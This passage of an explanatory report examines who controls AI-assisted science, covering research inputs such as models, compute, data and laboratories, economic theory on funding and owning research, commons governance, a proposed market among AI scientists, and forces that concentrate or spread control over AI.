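# Who Controls AI-Assisted Science: Concentrated, Shared and Fragmented Futures

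## What has to be organised, and three ways of doing it

AI-assisted science is research in which artificial intelligence (AI) carries out some of the steps that scientists used to do themselves, such as reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, planning tests, writing code and interpreting results. An *AI scientist* is an AI system, often a team of programs called agents, that takes most of these steps with little human direction. Even when such a system can produce a discovery, somebody still has to decide what it works on and who gets the result. In universities, researchers, funders and journals make those decisions, following customs that developed over a long time. There are few settled rules for cases where a company owns the model and pays to run it.

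A dispute in September 2026 illustrates the problem. The AI company Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had worked for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. The company said nobody had catalogued the pattern before. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported that the company's experts do not know what the system does. Some biologists responded that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in working out its function, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of press coverage. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched that work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).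 He wondered whether the company had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denies it, but Mestre said he would stop using Claude. Because Anthropic ran the model, the laboratory and the announcement, outside biologists have only its word about what information passed between them.

### What AI research systems can do in late 2026

The idea of an automated scientist is older than chatbots. In the 2000s, a robot called Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to choose between them and revised its estimates. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for new drugs. King (2026), who helped build both robots, recounts their history in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. He reserves the term "AI scientist" for systems that combine hypothesis, experiment and revision, which excludes programs that only search the literature or predict a protein's shape. Researchers at Chalmers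 University of Technology in Sweden have since updated Eve with language models and automated reasoning. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that their closed-loop laboratory can identify questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the outcomes.

Mathematics has moved fastest. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to a Google DeepMind paper, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), this took a large team of agents running frontier models (the most capable of their time) and a lot of money. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released.

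In the laboratory sciences, the thinking has also sped up, but the testing has not kept pace. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign to design small proteins that bind to 15 chosen targets. People gave Claude a long prompt and then no further scientific guidance. The longest design sessions lasted 48 hours, whereas making and testing such designs takes weeks. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs and confirmed 354 binders against 14 of the targets. All 90 designs for the remaining target, maltose-binding protein, failed. Anthropic compares its success rates of 23% to 35% with a typical 10% to 15%, but the comparison is loose because it picked mostly well-studied benchmark targets.

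The fields differ mainly in *validation*, the checking of a proposed result. A mathematician can write a *formal proof* in a language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, point out that mathematical systems can therefore generate and score huge numbers of candidates, whereas each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. A treatment for a chronic disease needs years of follow-up in patients, however fast the computer runs. People also still choose most of the problems. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to stay central to framing questions, judging results and taking responsibility for them.

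### The six research inputs

AI-assisted discovery requires models, compute, data, laboratories and instruments, ways to check results, and people who understand them. These inputs differ in how easily they can be copied, who holds them, and how hard it is to keep others from using them. Most disagreements about control arise from these differences.

A trained *model* is a file of numbers, and copying it costs almost nothing. Its owner can still exclude everyone else cheaply by keeping the file on its own servers and selling answers. Manyika (2026), a senior Google executive, writes in *Introductory Notes* that most frontier AI research now takes place in the private sector. Owners can also block only certain uses. In August 2026 Anthropic was blocking life-science research tasks in its most capable model because such work is *dual-use*, able to serve harmful ends as well as good ones. It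 was preparing an access programme for scientists at the time. The developer of an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, permanently gives up the power to exclude, since nobody can recall the copies. People can also share the software that turns a model into a research agent without sharing the model itself. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenScientist, which is open source and which experts evaluated on five biomedical case studies.

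*Compute*, the computing capacity that trains and runs models, cannot be copied, and an hour on a chip given to one user is unavailable to others. Anthropic allowed up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for one 48-hour protein-design run, the equivalent of about 260 chips running continuously. Companies and governments own the large clusters and lose nothing by turning an applicant away. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, cite surveys in which only 10% of scientists had state-of-the-art hardware and only 5% of Africa's AI research community had the computing power for complex AI tasks. Tomašev and colleagues regard compute as the most reliable point for a regulator to enforce rules on who may do what, because algorithms and data are so easy to copy.

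*Data* are expensive to produce and cheap to copy. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, began with seven entries in 1971; by Channing and Ghosh's count it now has more than 230,000, and users make 10 million downloads a day. They argue that good datasets stay useful for decades while most models lose their influence quickly. Drug companies keep many of their test results private, including the failures, so an AI scientist that has read only public data may propose experiments that have already failed elsewhere. Privacy law stops many medical and genetic records from leaving the institution that holds them. Holders can withhold data with almost no effort before release, but it is close to impossible to restrict access afterwards. Sharing data can also take a lot of work, even when the holder is willing. Matching up nine files from a public cancer-imaging archive took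 329.5 hours over six months. AI agents can also struggle to retrieve open data accurately. When Luebbert and her team asked several research agents to retrieve sequences from a public virus database, even the strongest fell short of the accuracy a reliable dataset needs, until the team gave them a purpose-built retrieval tool.

*Laboratories and instruments* can be in only one place at a time. Universities, drug companies and governments own them, and some, like the particle collider at CERN, are so large that groups of countries pay for them. Owners exclude people by default, with a locked door or a waiting list. But people elsewhere can still use a laboratory's services. A contract laboratory will test anyone's design for a fee, which is how a software company could run a protein campaign. Materials can be another chokepoint. A few suppliers dominate the supply chain for the rare-earth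 elements that high-performance magnets need, and that supply chain is exposed to politics.

*Means of checking* range from free to very expensive. Lean is open-source, so anyone who has a formal proof can recheck it. A drug trial needs volunteers, clinics and regulators, and Tomašev and colleagues quote an estimate of about $2.6 billion for the full cost of bringing a new drug to market. A discoverer who owns no equipment can still block checking by withholding the proof file, the data or the exact method.

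*People who understand* a field take years to train. Employers can hire them and bind them to secrecy but cannot stop them from thinking, and many leave. Manyika records the worry that academic and national laboratories are losing staff to private firms. Some of what these people know can be copied once it is written down. Anthropic describes a team that found Claude diagnosing rare diseases quite differently from a clinician. The team interviewed an expert, documented the procedure step by step and taught it to the model, which then performed well. It is still unclear how much expertise can be taught to models this way, or where the next experts will come from if students leave the hard thinking to machines.

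The holder of a model or dataset can share it by releasing it once, but sharing compute, a laboratory or an expert's time requires someone to run a queue, judge applications and renew the funding every year.

### Concentrated, commons-based and fragmented control

Two questions are enough to define three arrangements: how many parties control the main inputs, and how much passes between them.

| Arrangement | Who controls the main inputs | What passes between parties |
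|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | One or a few companies or governments, which also choose the questions and decide on release | Whatever the controllers sell, license or publish, for as long as they wish |
| Commons-based | Many contributors, under rules that the research community or a public body makes and enforces | Most inputs and results, as a matter of right |
| Fragmented | Several blocs or organisations, each with its own inputs and results | Little |

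Control is still concentrated when a company gives its results away, because the company can stop doing so. A commons can have strict conditions of entry. For example, a public body might let approved users work with a dangerous biological model on its own servers without ever handing over the model, an arrangement usually called *structured access*. This can still be a commons, provided the body answers to the users or the public and applies the same rules to everyone. The classification also depends on whether one looks at a single country or the whole world. If two rival states each have a single dominant laboratory, control is concentrated within each country but fragmented globally.

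Real systems combine these arrangements. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a company's product, but DeepMind trained it on the publicly funded Protein Data Bank and demonstrated its accuracy in CASP, a blind prediction contest that the research community has run since 1994. The company then released more than 200 million predicted structures, which more than 3.3 million scientists have used, by Manyika's figures. For its protein campaign, Anthropic used a closed model with publicly available design programs, paid outside laboratories for testing, and then published the prompts and data. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at the Allen Institute, a nonprofit bioscience organisation, are building AI agents into their daily work with Anthropic's closed tools. Governments also create combinations, such as the Genesis Mission, which brings companies' models to US federal data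 and supercomputers. A single label for a country or decade therefore hides much of this variation, and it is safer to consider one input at a time.

### Seven yardsticks

No single measure is enough to rank the arrangements, and people who prefer different ones often judge them by different measures. The *rate of discovery* should count results that survive checking and the *follow-on research* that builds on them; unread manuscripts add little to it.

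On the *choice of questions*, Tomašev and colleagues expect that if private industry comes to hold most of the compute, agents would go to profitable applied work and too few would work on basic theory. They point to tropical diseases, which drug research long neglected because the patients were poor. The *distribution of benefits* concerns who may use a result and at what price. They observe that taxpayers often fund early research while private investors collect the returns, and that many frontier models are trained on publicly funded papers and data.

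*Safety* covers both deliberate misuse of dual-use research and accidents, since an AI scientist may direct real equipment. *Correction of errors* is how quickly outsiders find a false result and get it withdrawn. Speed matters more with machines because AI scientists could automate error, as King warns, and later work may build on a false finding before anyone has repeated the experiment. The two yardsticks can conflict, because publishing a method in full makes it easier to misuse as well as to replicate.

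Channing and Ghosh give a good reason to keep *human understanding* on the list, though it is harder to measure and some would leave it off. They describe a model that predicted the paths of planets with high accuracy but had not learned Newton's law of gravitation. Someone with only its predictions would know where Mars will be but have no law to apply to a new problem. Several of the world's leading mathematicians raised a related concern in a September 2026 declaration, warning that mass automation of proofs may work against their field's purpose of advancing human understanding.

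*Ease of changing course* measures how easily a society could leave an arrangement that has turned out badly. In the extreme case, called *lock-in*, leaving is very difficult or impossible. Both open and closed models carry this risk. Nobody can take back an open-weight model that proves dangerous. A company with a closed model could release it at any time, but each year of keeping it closed may give the company more money and influence to resist doing so. Over decades, this criterion probably deserves more weight than the others, because a society that can still change course can correct its mistakes on them.

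### From past and present evidence to a long future

None of the three arrangements has run for long with capable AI scientists in it, so every claim about the next fifty years is an inference. Tomašev and colleagues, writing about AI scientists that mine old datasets, point out that records reflect what happened under past conditions, and that extending them to new conditions takes extra assumptions. The same is true of forecasts, so it is useful to name the assumptions behind them.

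A *natural experiment* is an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions for some groups and not others. Suppose one shows that cheaper access to a research material led to more follow-on work. If this happened because more people could try out their ideas, the finding should apply fairly well to laboratories full of AI agents. If it happened because access drew in students looking for a career, the finding may not apply at all. Some of the relevant conditions look likely to last. Files will stay easy to copy, a crop trial will still need a growing season, and people will still want money and credit. But the effort needed to produce an idea, the number of people a project needs and the speed of the work are all changing.

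Each kind of evidence has a weakness for this purpose. Economic theory can handle situations that nobody has seen, but only as well as its premises fit them. Controlled experiments and simulations can isolate a cause, but usually on a small scale and over a short time. Scenario exercises and surveys record what informed people think is possible, which is weak evidence of what will happen. There are no past cases of worldwide lock-in of AI-run science, so any estimate of its probability rests on an argument about the mechanisms that could cause it.

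Observations of present systems are the most direct evidence, but they go out of date the fastest. In 2025 Channing and Ghosh wrote that companies' "AI scientists" mostly searched and summarised the literature and largely avoided experimental validation. But by August 2026 Anthropic had sent more than a thousand of Claude's protein designs to outside laboratories for testing.

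## Economic theory on sharing and owning research

Much of the economic theory of research starts from the fact that one person's use of a finding takes nothing away from anyone else, and better machines don't change that. The theory gives little idea of how large an effect will be. Economists also developed it with human scientists in mind, who draw salaries, want credit and dislike taking orders. Conclusions that depend on one of those traits may not carry over to AI agents.

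### Why markets underfund basic research

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson made the standard argument that companies may not fund research even when its total benefits exceed its cost. Suppose a study would cost 10 and save each of 50 companies 1, so society would gain 40 overall. A company that ran the study would save only 1 itself, so unless it could collect at least 9 from the others, it would lose money, and no company would run the study.

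In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) explained why it is so hard to earn money from research. Research is risky, and insurance cannot remove the risk, because a researcher whose policy paid out on failure would have less reason to succeed. Large companies can partly insure themselves by running many small projects. Firms also struggle to keep findings to themselves, since using a finding tends to reveal it and employees take what they know to their next job. Producing a finding costs the same whether one firm uses it or a thousand do, so any price above the cost of passing it on turns away people who would have benefited. To the extent that a firm earns money from a finding, other people use it too little.

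Selling information raises another problem, which economists call Arrow's information paradox. Buyers cannot judge what a finding is worth without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Strong property rights would solve this, but Arrow thought no law could fully protect something so intangible.

Basic research suffers most, because its main use is as an input to other research. Arrow gives the example of a metal that turns out to resist high heat. A manufacturer who uses the metal for that reason could in principle pay the discoverer. But another researcher may read about the result, test related metals and find a better one. That researcher and everyone who profits from the better metal would also owe the original discoverer something. Patent law would have to be impossibly intricate to collect all these payments.

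Arrow also compared how much an outside inventor and a monopolist would gain from the same invention. If a much cheaper process would earn its owner 100 a year, an outsider who can license it to a competitive industry gains the full 100, while a monopolist already earning 60 from the old process gains only 40. This counts against a concentrated arrangement in which only the dominant company can invent. The argument does not apply to a company with a temporary lead that newcomers can challenge, and a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits of its discoveries.

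Companies still do some basic research. They did more than 22% of basic research in the United States between 1993 and 1997, according to a National Science Foundation survey cited in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008). One reason the economist Nathan Rosenberg gave is that a firm may need to take part in a research community to keep up with it, according to AcaWiki's summary of his article, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*

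Others reject the case for public funding. Terence Kealey argued in a 1996 book that science would do better without government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, called his reading wide but selective. A 2020 Cato Institute brief argues that even in 1945 the evidence did not support the idea that government funding produces growth through science and technology. This dispute about history does not affect Arrow's point that charging for a finding keeps some people from using it, no matter who paid for it.

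Aghion and colleagues point out that the underfunding argument explains why basic research needs a subsidy, but not why the money should go to a university rather than a company.

### How open science pays researchers

One answer is that universities reward research differently. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David developed this idea in several papers, above all *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). Their earlier paper, *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985), distinguished the scientific community, which adds to a public stock of knowledge, from the technological community, which seeks private income from discoveries.

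*The Economic Logic of “Open Science”* (David, 2003) describes how science rewards researchers. They receive a fixed salary, often for teaching, which protects them against the high chance that exploratory work leads nowhere. Promotion, prizes, better access to equipment and the respect of colleagues depend on being first. A second paper reporting the same result adds little beyond a check, so the reward goes to whoever has *priority*, meaning the first to make the finding known. Researchers can't claim priority for a finding they keep secret, so the desire for credit gives them a reason to publish quickly.

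Publication lets others test a result and find uses for it that the discoverer never thought of. Because other researchers judge the work, open science also steers people towards questions that help their colleagues. Its drawbacks are that rivals race each other, hold back raw data and neglect the dull work of documenting databases. David considers open science uniquely suited to expanding reliable knowledge, and commercial research better at turning knowledge into wealth. He thinks each works less well in the long run without the other.

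The owner of an AI scientist may want credit even if the AI does not, as Anthropic did for its enzyme finding. But a company can announce a result without releasing enough for others to use it, and its income does not depend on referees. Human employees have been one source of pressure for openness inside firms. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) analyses the conflict between scientists' "taste for science", which leads them to want to publish, and their employers' interest in secrecy. A firm whose researchers are mostly AI agents would probably face less of this pressure.

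### What exclusive rights pay for and what they block

Credit may be enough to reward a discovery, but it does not pay for a clinical trial. If rivals can copy a promising compound as soon as it passes its tests, competition will push the price down towards the cost of manufacture. A company that expects this will not pay for the tests, because it could not recover the money. A patent gives the company some years of exclusive sales in return for disclosing the invention. Society accepts high prices during those years in exchange for a drug it would not otherwise have.

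It is unclear how this bargain applies to AI. According to Tomašev and colleagues, patent offices and courts have been reluctant to recognise a machine as an inventor, so a discovery that AI makes almost alone may go straight into the public domain. Anyone could then use it, but companies might refuse to pay for testing, or keep their findings as trade secrets. The case for exclusive rights remains even if AI lowers the cost of producing ideas, because companies need those rights mainly to recover the cost of testing, which is still high.

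The case is weaker for findings whose main use is in research. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, observed that most analyses of patents assume the patent covers a finished product, where the harm is a higher price. The holder of a patent on a research input can decide who works on a problem, and Nelson reported that some holders had used this power to keep competing researchers out. Such exclusion is serious because nobody knows in advance which route to an invention will work, so progress needs many groups trying different ones.

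Nelson also admitted that he was wrong to assume in 1959 that nobody could patent natural phenomena. US courts had allowed patents on purified natural substances since a case about adrenaline early in the twentieth century. He described a later patent on an antibody that recognises a marker on the surface of stem cells. The patent also claimed any other antibody that recognises the marker, which in effect gave the holder ownership of the marker itself.

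Many owners can cause as much trouble as one. In 1998 the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned of an *anticommons* in biomedical research, in which so many people can exclude others from a resource that nobody uses it. Aghion and colleagues quote their fear that early-stage rights "may be stifling life-saving innovations further downstream". Suppose a project worth 100 needs licences from ten patent holders, and each asks for 12. The total is 120, so the project doesn't go ahead, although all ten would have earned something if each had asked for 9. If only one owner cut their price to 9, the total would still be 117, more than the project is worth.

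This shows that an anticommons can happen, but how often it does has to be measured. AI agents could make owners easier to find by searching patent registers in seconds, and could negotiate with them just as quickly. But an owner could still hold out for more money, and agents could also file new claims much faster than people do.

### Governing a shared resource

Putting results in the public domain avoids the anticommons, but somebody still has to maintain them. Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom addressed that problem in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007). Ostrom had spent decades studying fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed successfully without a private owner or a government in charge.

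Readers cannot use up an article the way too many boats can empty a fishery. The main dangers to a knowledge commons are that someone restricts access to it, people stop contributing, or bad material accumulates. Hess and Ostrom also distinguished an idea from the document that records it and the facility that stores it. This distinction is useful for AI-assisted science because servers and laboratories can be overcrowded even when all the ideas and files are free.

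In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight principles she found in long-lived commons. The right-hand column below applies them to a data archive or computing cluster that universities share.

| Ostrom's principle | In a shared archive or cluster |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use it and what it contains |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Groups that use more computing time contribute more |
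| Users help to change the rules | Researchers have a vote on quotas and data standards |
| Monitoring | People who answer to the users check usage and data quality |
| Graduated sanctions | A late data deposit brings a warning, and repeated abuse ends access |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A panel rules quickly on competing claims to machine time |
| Outside authorities respect the group's right to organise | Governments and host companies do not override its rules |
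| Nested layers in large systems | Laboratories, national bodies and an international council each handle their own level |

Ostrom found these patterns mostly in small, stable communities and did not prescribe them. AI agents would make boundaries harder to enforce. One person can create thousands of agents under different names, so giving every user a fair share requires identifying the people or institutions behind the agents. But agents could make monitoring much cheaper. The principles also do not solve the problem of funding. Farmers can maintain an irrigation canal with their own labour, but researchers need money to build a large computing cluster.

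### When a project should move from a university to a company

Aghion and colleagues ask at what point a line of research should pass from open academic work to private ownership. They assume that ideas can have strong legal protection at every stage, so their result does not depend on knowledge leaking out. The two settings differ in who controls the work, since a company can tell its scientists what to work on while a university commits to letting them choose. Scientists who value that freedom will work for less. The economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that each new biology PhD received and found that those with more freedom paid roughly 20% to 30% less.

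In the model, research proceeds in stages and yields a product to sell only if every stage succeeds. An illustrative line of research has three stages and a final product worth 90. Each stage has a 0.5 chance of success if someone works on it. A company pays 10 per stage and directs the work. An academic costs 2 but follows the line only 60% of the time, so an academic stage succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The model is solved by *backward induction*, which starts at the last stage, finds the better choice there, and uses its value to work out the stage before.

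| Stage | Value of success | Company | Academic | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (last) | 90 | 0.5 × 90 − 10 = 35 | 0.3 × 90 − 2 = 25 | Company |
| 2 | 35 | 0.5 × 35 − 10 = 7.5 | 0.3 × 35 − 2 = 8.5 | Academic |
| 1 | 8.5 | 0.5 × 8.5 − 10 = −5.75 | 0.3 × 8.5 − 2 = 0.55 | Academic |

With academics at the two earlier stages and a company at the last, the line is worth 0.55 at the outset, so it is just worth starting. It would not be worth starting if either group ran all three stages, because its value would be −6.25 with a company throughout and −0.35 with academics throughout.

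With these numbers, the company is the better choice whenever success at a stage is worth more than 40. Close to the product, a detour wastes so much value that directing the work is worth the cost. Further away, keeping costs down matters more. Aghion and colleagues prove that it is never best to start in a company and move to a university later, even if the chance of success varies from stage to stage.

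A line of research can also move to a company too soon. After stage 1 succeeds, the remaining work is worth 7.5 to a company, so a university's licensing office could find a buyer at once. Selling at that point cuts the line's value at the outset from 0.55 to 0.25. The early sale raises the chance of reaching a product from 4.5% to 7.5%, but the extra salaries cost more than the improvement is worth. If academics cost 2.3 instead of 2, the line would be worth 0.16 with the best timing and −0.05 with the early sale, so a funder who expected the early sale would never start it.

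Early sale can also lower the chance of success when the number of researchers can vary, because the company hires too few people while the payoff is still remote. In an eight-stage example from Aghion and colleagues, the project succeeds 7.8% of the time under the best policy, which keeps three stages in academia, and 4.4% of the time under early sale, which keeps only one there.

So far the model has treated academics' detours as worthless. In a second version, detours can open new lines of research that are too far from any product for a company to fund. This is a reason to keep a project in a university longer. In the three-stage example, even the last stage should stay academic if the average detour is worth more than 25. The model therefore predicts that an idea will lead to more varied follow-on research in academia than in a company. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues later tested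 the model against evidence from mouse genetics in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*.

### Extending the model to AI agents

The 2008 article does not discuss AI, so these calculations extend its model. If AI agents cost a company 2 per stage and work on whatever it chooses, the last stage is worth 43, the middle stage 19.5 and the first 7.75. A company would then be willing to run the whole line, which is worth 14 times as much as the best arrangement with human researchers. Universities lose their cost advantage because companies do not have to pay agents extra for giving up their freedom.

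Companies have also lost their advantage, since a university could give the same agents the same instructions. If cost and focus are equal, the model gives no reason to prefer either, and the choice depends on the older arguments about payment and access. The problem that Nelson and Arrow described remains even when agents are cheap. A company that could capture only a quarter of the product's value would value the line of research at −0.69 and not pursue it, although it is worth 7.75 to society.

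Laboratory costs change the result again. If every stage needs another 10 in laboratory work, the line run entirely by agents is worth −9.75 and nobody should start it. The version without laboratory costs may describe mathematics fairly well, since a computer can check a formal proof. In drug development, laboratory work is likely to be most of the cost, so cheaper thinking will help less.

Cheap agents would also let companies afford many more detours. But human academics take detours out of curiosity, whereas a company has to decide to send its agents on them and has little reason to if it cannot profit. Independent researchers may therefore remain valuable mainly for the variety of questions they ask, even when their low pay is no longer an advantage.

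### A proposed market among AI scientists

In September 2026 Tomašev and colleagues proposed a market in which AI agents and human researchers would trade ideas, data and laboratory time. An agent with a hypothesis would first record a digital fingerprint of it, to prove when it had the idea. Other agents would bet credits on whether the hypothesis was sound and testable, and these bets would set a price. A laboratory could then buy a licence to test the hypothesis. If the test succeeded, a software contract would automatically pay royalties to the originator. The scheme combines the priority system with property rights, because the first to record an idea gets a share of the income.

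Parts of the proposal address known failures of research. To encourage replication, the market would hold back some of the income from a new finding and pay an independent laboratory a bounty to repeat the work. The discoverer would receive the rest only if the repeat succeeded. Failed experiments are harder to trade because a laboratory that advertises a failed catalyst has already given the information away, a problem known as Arrow's paradox. The proposal suggests a registry of coded experiment descriptions, where an agent could find out that somebody had already run its planned experiment and then pay to see the result.

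Governments would build and subsidise public compute reserves for basic science, which would also receive the money from a small levy on commercial licences. For sensitive transactions, Tomašev and colleagues suggest shared clearing houses that research institutions, funders and regulators would run together. They compare these to SWIFT, the network banks use for international payment messages.

Much would depend on who ran the clearing houses. A consortium that answered to researchers could make the market part of a commons, but a single company with most of the compute could use the same software to strengthen its own control. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that wealthy institutions would have an edge. Anyone selling a negative result would have to lock up money as a guarantee against fraud, and rich groups could do so for longer. Dividing the rights to each discovery into many tradable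 shares also risks an anticommons, unless the contracts settle in advance who can license the whole discovery.

The market looks most useful where a result is quick to check. A replication bounty can specify the experiment and the standard of success beforehand. Pricing an early idea is much harder, as the three-stage example with human researchers shows. If traders estimate the chance of success at each stage as 0.45 when it is really 0.5, the value of the last stage falls only from 35 to 30.5. But the value of the whole line of research at the outset falls from 0.55 to −0.32, so traders would reject a project that was worth starting. Traders would rarely know the odds of an untested idea to within 0.05.

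Tomašev and colleagues concede that they cannot always price a hypothesis before testing it, and that the value of fundamental work may take decades to appear. They therefore propose a fund that would eventually pay for work that had proved valuable. The originator would receive a certificate entitling its holder to a share of any future reward, and could sell it to investors to raise money in the meantime.

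The fund would need an objective way to measure the impact of a finding, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that none exists. They regard citation counts as deeply flawed. Logs of what each agent used could show which later results depended on an idea, but not how much those results were worth. Laboratories have to pay for materials and staff long before any reward arrives, so under the proposal, rewards would supplement government grants. Public funders would still have to choose and finance much basic research, where Nelson and Arrow expected markets to do worst.

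## Economic and technical models of what concentrates or spreads control

A market among AI scientists could become a commons or one company's property, depending on who held the models, compute and laboratories. Economists have mostly studied what concentrates or spreads control of these inputs in the AI industry as a whole. Their results need adjusting for research, because a slightly older model is still useful to a customer, but a scientist who makes a discovery second may get nothing.

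### Training costs and economies of scale

Training a leading model is expensive, but using it to answer one more question costs very little. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) traces two advantages to this cost structure. A company's average cost per answer falls as it gains users (*economies of scale*). The same model can also serve chemists, mathematicians and doctors, so its owner can spread the cost of training over many fields (*economies of scope*), while a specialist rival has to recover its costs from a single field.

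In the extreme, these advantages produce a *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. The number of firms that can survive depends largely on how large fixed costs are compared with the market. Suppose customers together pay 60 a year more than it costs to answer their questions, and each company must spend 10 a year on training. Six companies can survive. If training costs then triple every year while the market only doubles, after two years customers pay 240 more than it costs to answer their questions and each company must spend 90 on training, so only two can survive. If the market also triples every year, six can still survive. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading systems had roughly tripled every year, but they could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

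Spending has kept climbing since then. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends. The 2026 figure probably includes the cost of serving customers, so it probably overstates the fixed cost of remaining competitive.

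The main reply comes from *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* by Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, who argue that training is cheap relative to demand. By their rough figures, OpenAI may have spent $1 billion to train GPT-5 and about $5 billion a year to run its models, and it expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. They also argue that a company can follow the leaders closely at low cost. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, yet in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the research that made the model possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research costs, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's method.

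They give two reasons to expect such followers to keep appearing. First, better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given ability about every eight months. Second, ability rises slowly with the compute spent on training, so a rival with a much smaller budget is only somewhat behind. Large training costs therefore favour concentration mainly when a six-month-old model isn't good enough.

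Public laboratories face an extra difficulty because their equipment ages quickly. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, notes that computing hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years and that models need retraining as knowledge advances. A government that funds a cluster once, as it might fund a telescope, will soon own outdated hardware. The chip market is also more concentrated than the market for models. One estimate from early 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98%, and export controls now add national barriers. Goldstein and Salib exclude chips and cloud computing from their argument and agree that those markets look more concentrated.

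### Better models that help to build the next ones

A company whose models write code and run experiments can use them to build their successors, which Korinek and Vipra call an "intelligence feedback loop". They argue that a company with better internal models than its rivals makes faster progress on the next version, and that its lead may grow until nobody can catch up, provided further progress does not become harder too quickly.

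Feedback can make a lead more valuable even if the lead never gets longer. Suppose a follower stays four months behind the leader. If ability doubles every year on some scale, the leader's ability is 26% higher than the follower's. If feedback shortens the doubling time to two months, the leader's ability is four times the follower's, although the follower will still reach the leader's current level in four months.

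The loop has limits. Training experiments need chips and time, however quickly an AI thinks of them, and followers can learn from published methods and hire the leader's staff. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. But the leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strong the loop has become. The loop favours concentration most when companies keep both their best models and their methods to themselves. AI laboratories used to publish model designs quite freely, but competition had ended that by 2023. To weaken the loop, Korinek and Vipra suggest compulsory sharing of research results or quick outside access to the best tools.

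### Data that come only from use

AI models gain much less value from each new user than social networks do, because one scientist gets no direct benefit when another signs up for the same model. Users generate data that can improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra say that such data are not the main source of better quality. Goldstein and Salib go further and argue that user data hardly matter. Developers now improve models largely by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to success. Progress then depends on engineers who build good practice problems.

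This argument fits mathematics better than laboratory science, where checking most answers requires an experiment. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that usage data may become important again for physical work, such as when a model learns an electrician's job by directing a person on site. A company whose agents worked in thousands of laboratories could see which experiments failed. Few journals publish that information, and no rival could buy it. Mestre's worry about his conversations with Claude concerned this kind of knowledge.

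Contracts can change whether control is concentrated or spread. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that sets its fee and degree of openness, a customer that adapts the model for its own users, and a rival that arrives later. The developer finds it harder to keep the customer if the customer can take its accumulated experience to the rival's model. A laboratory can do this if it owns its agents' logs in a format other models can read. If the developer alone holds the logs, each experiment makes it harder for the laboratory to leave. If several developers each build up private records from different laboratories, control is likely to fragment.

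### Falling prices and open-weight models

Falling prices tend to spread control. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year. If the cost of a research run followed the same trend, a run that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 in a year and $590 in two.

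The real path would be less even. Prices fall fastest just after models first reach a level of ability, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. After a year, a run that needs a brand-new ability would cost less than $7,700, while one that needs a two-year-old ability would still cost about $21,000. Other estimates of the decline are lower, such as the 5- to 10-fold a year in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A long research project involves failed attempts and human checking, which may not get cheaper at the same rate. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the decline. Scarcity could also slow the decline in prices. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported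 in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

Open-weight models spread ability further still. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models depend on the test.

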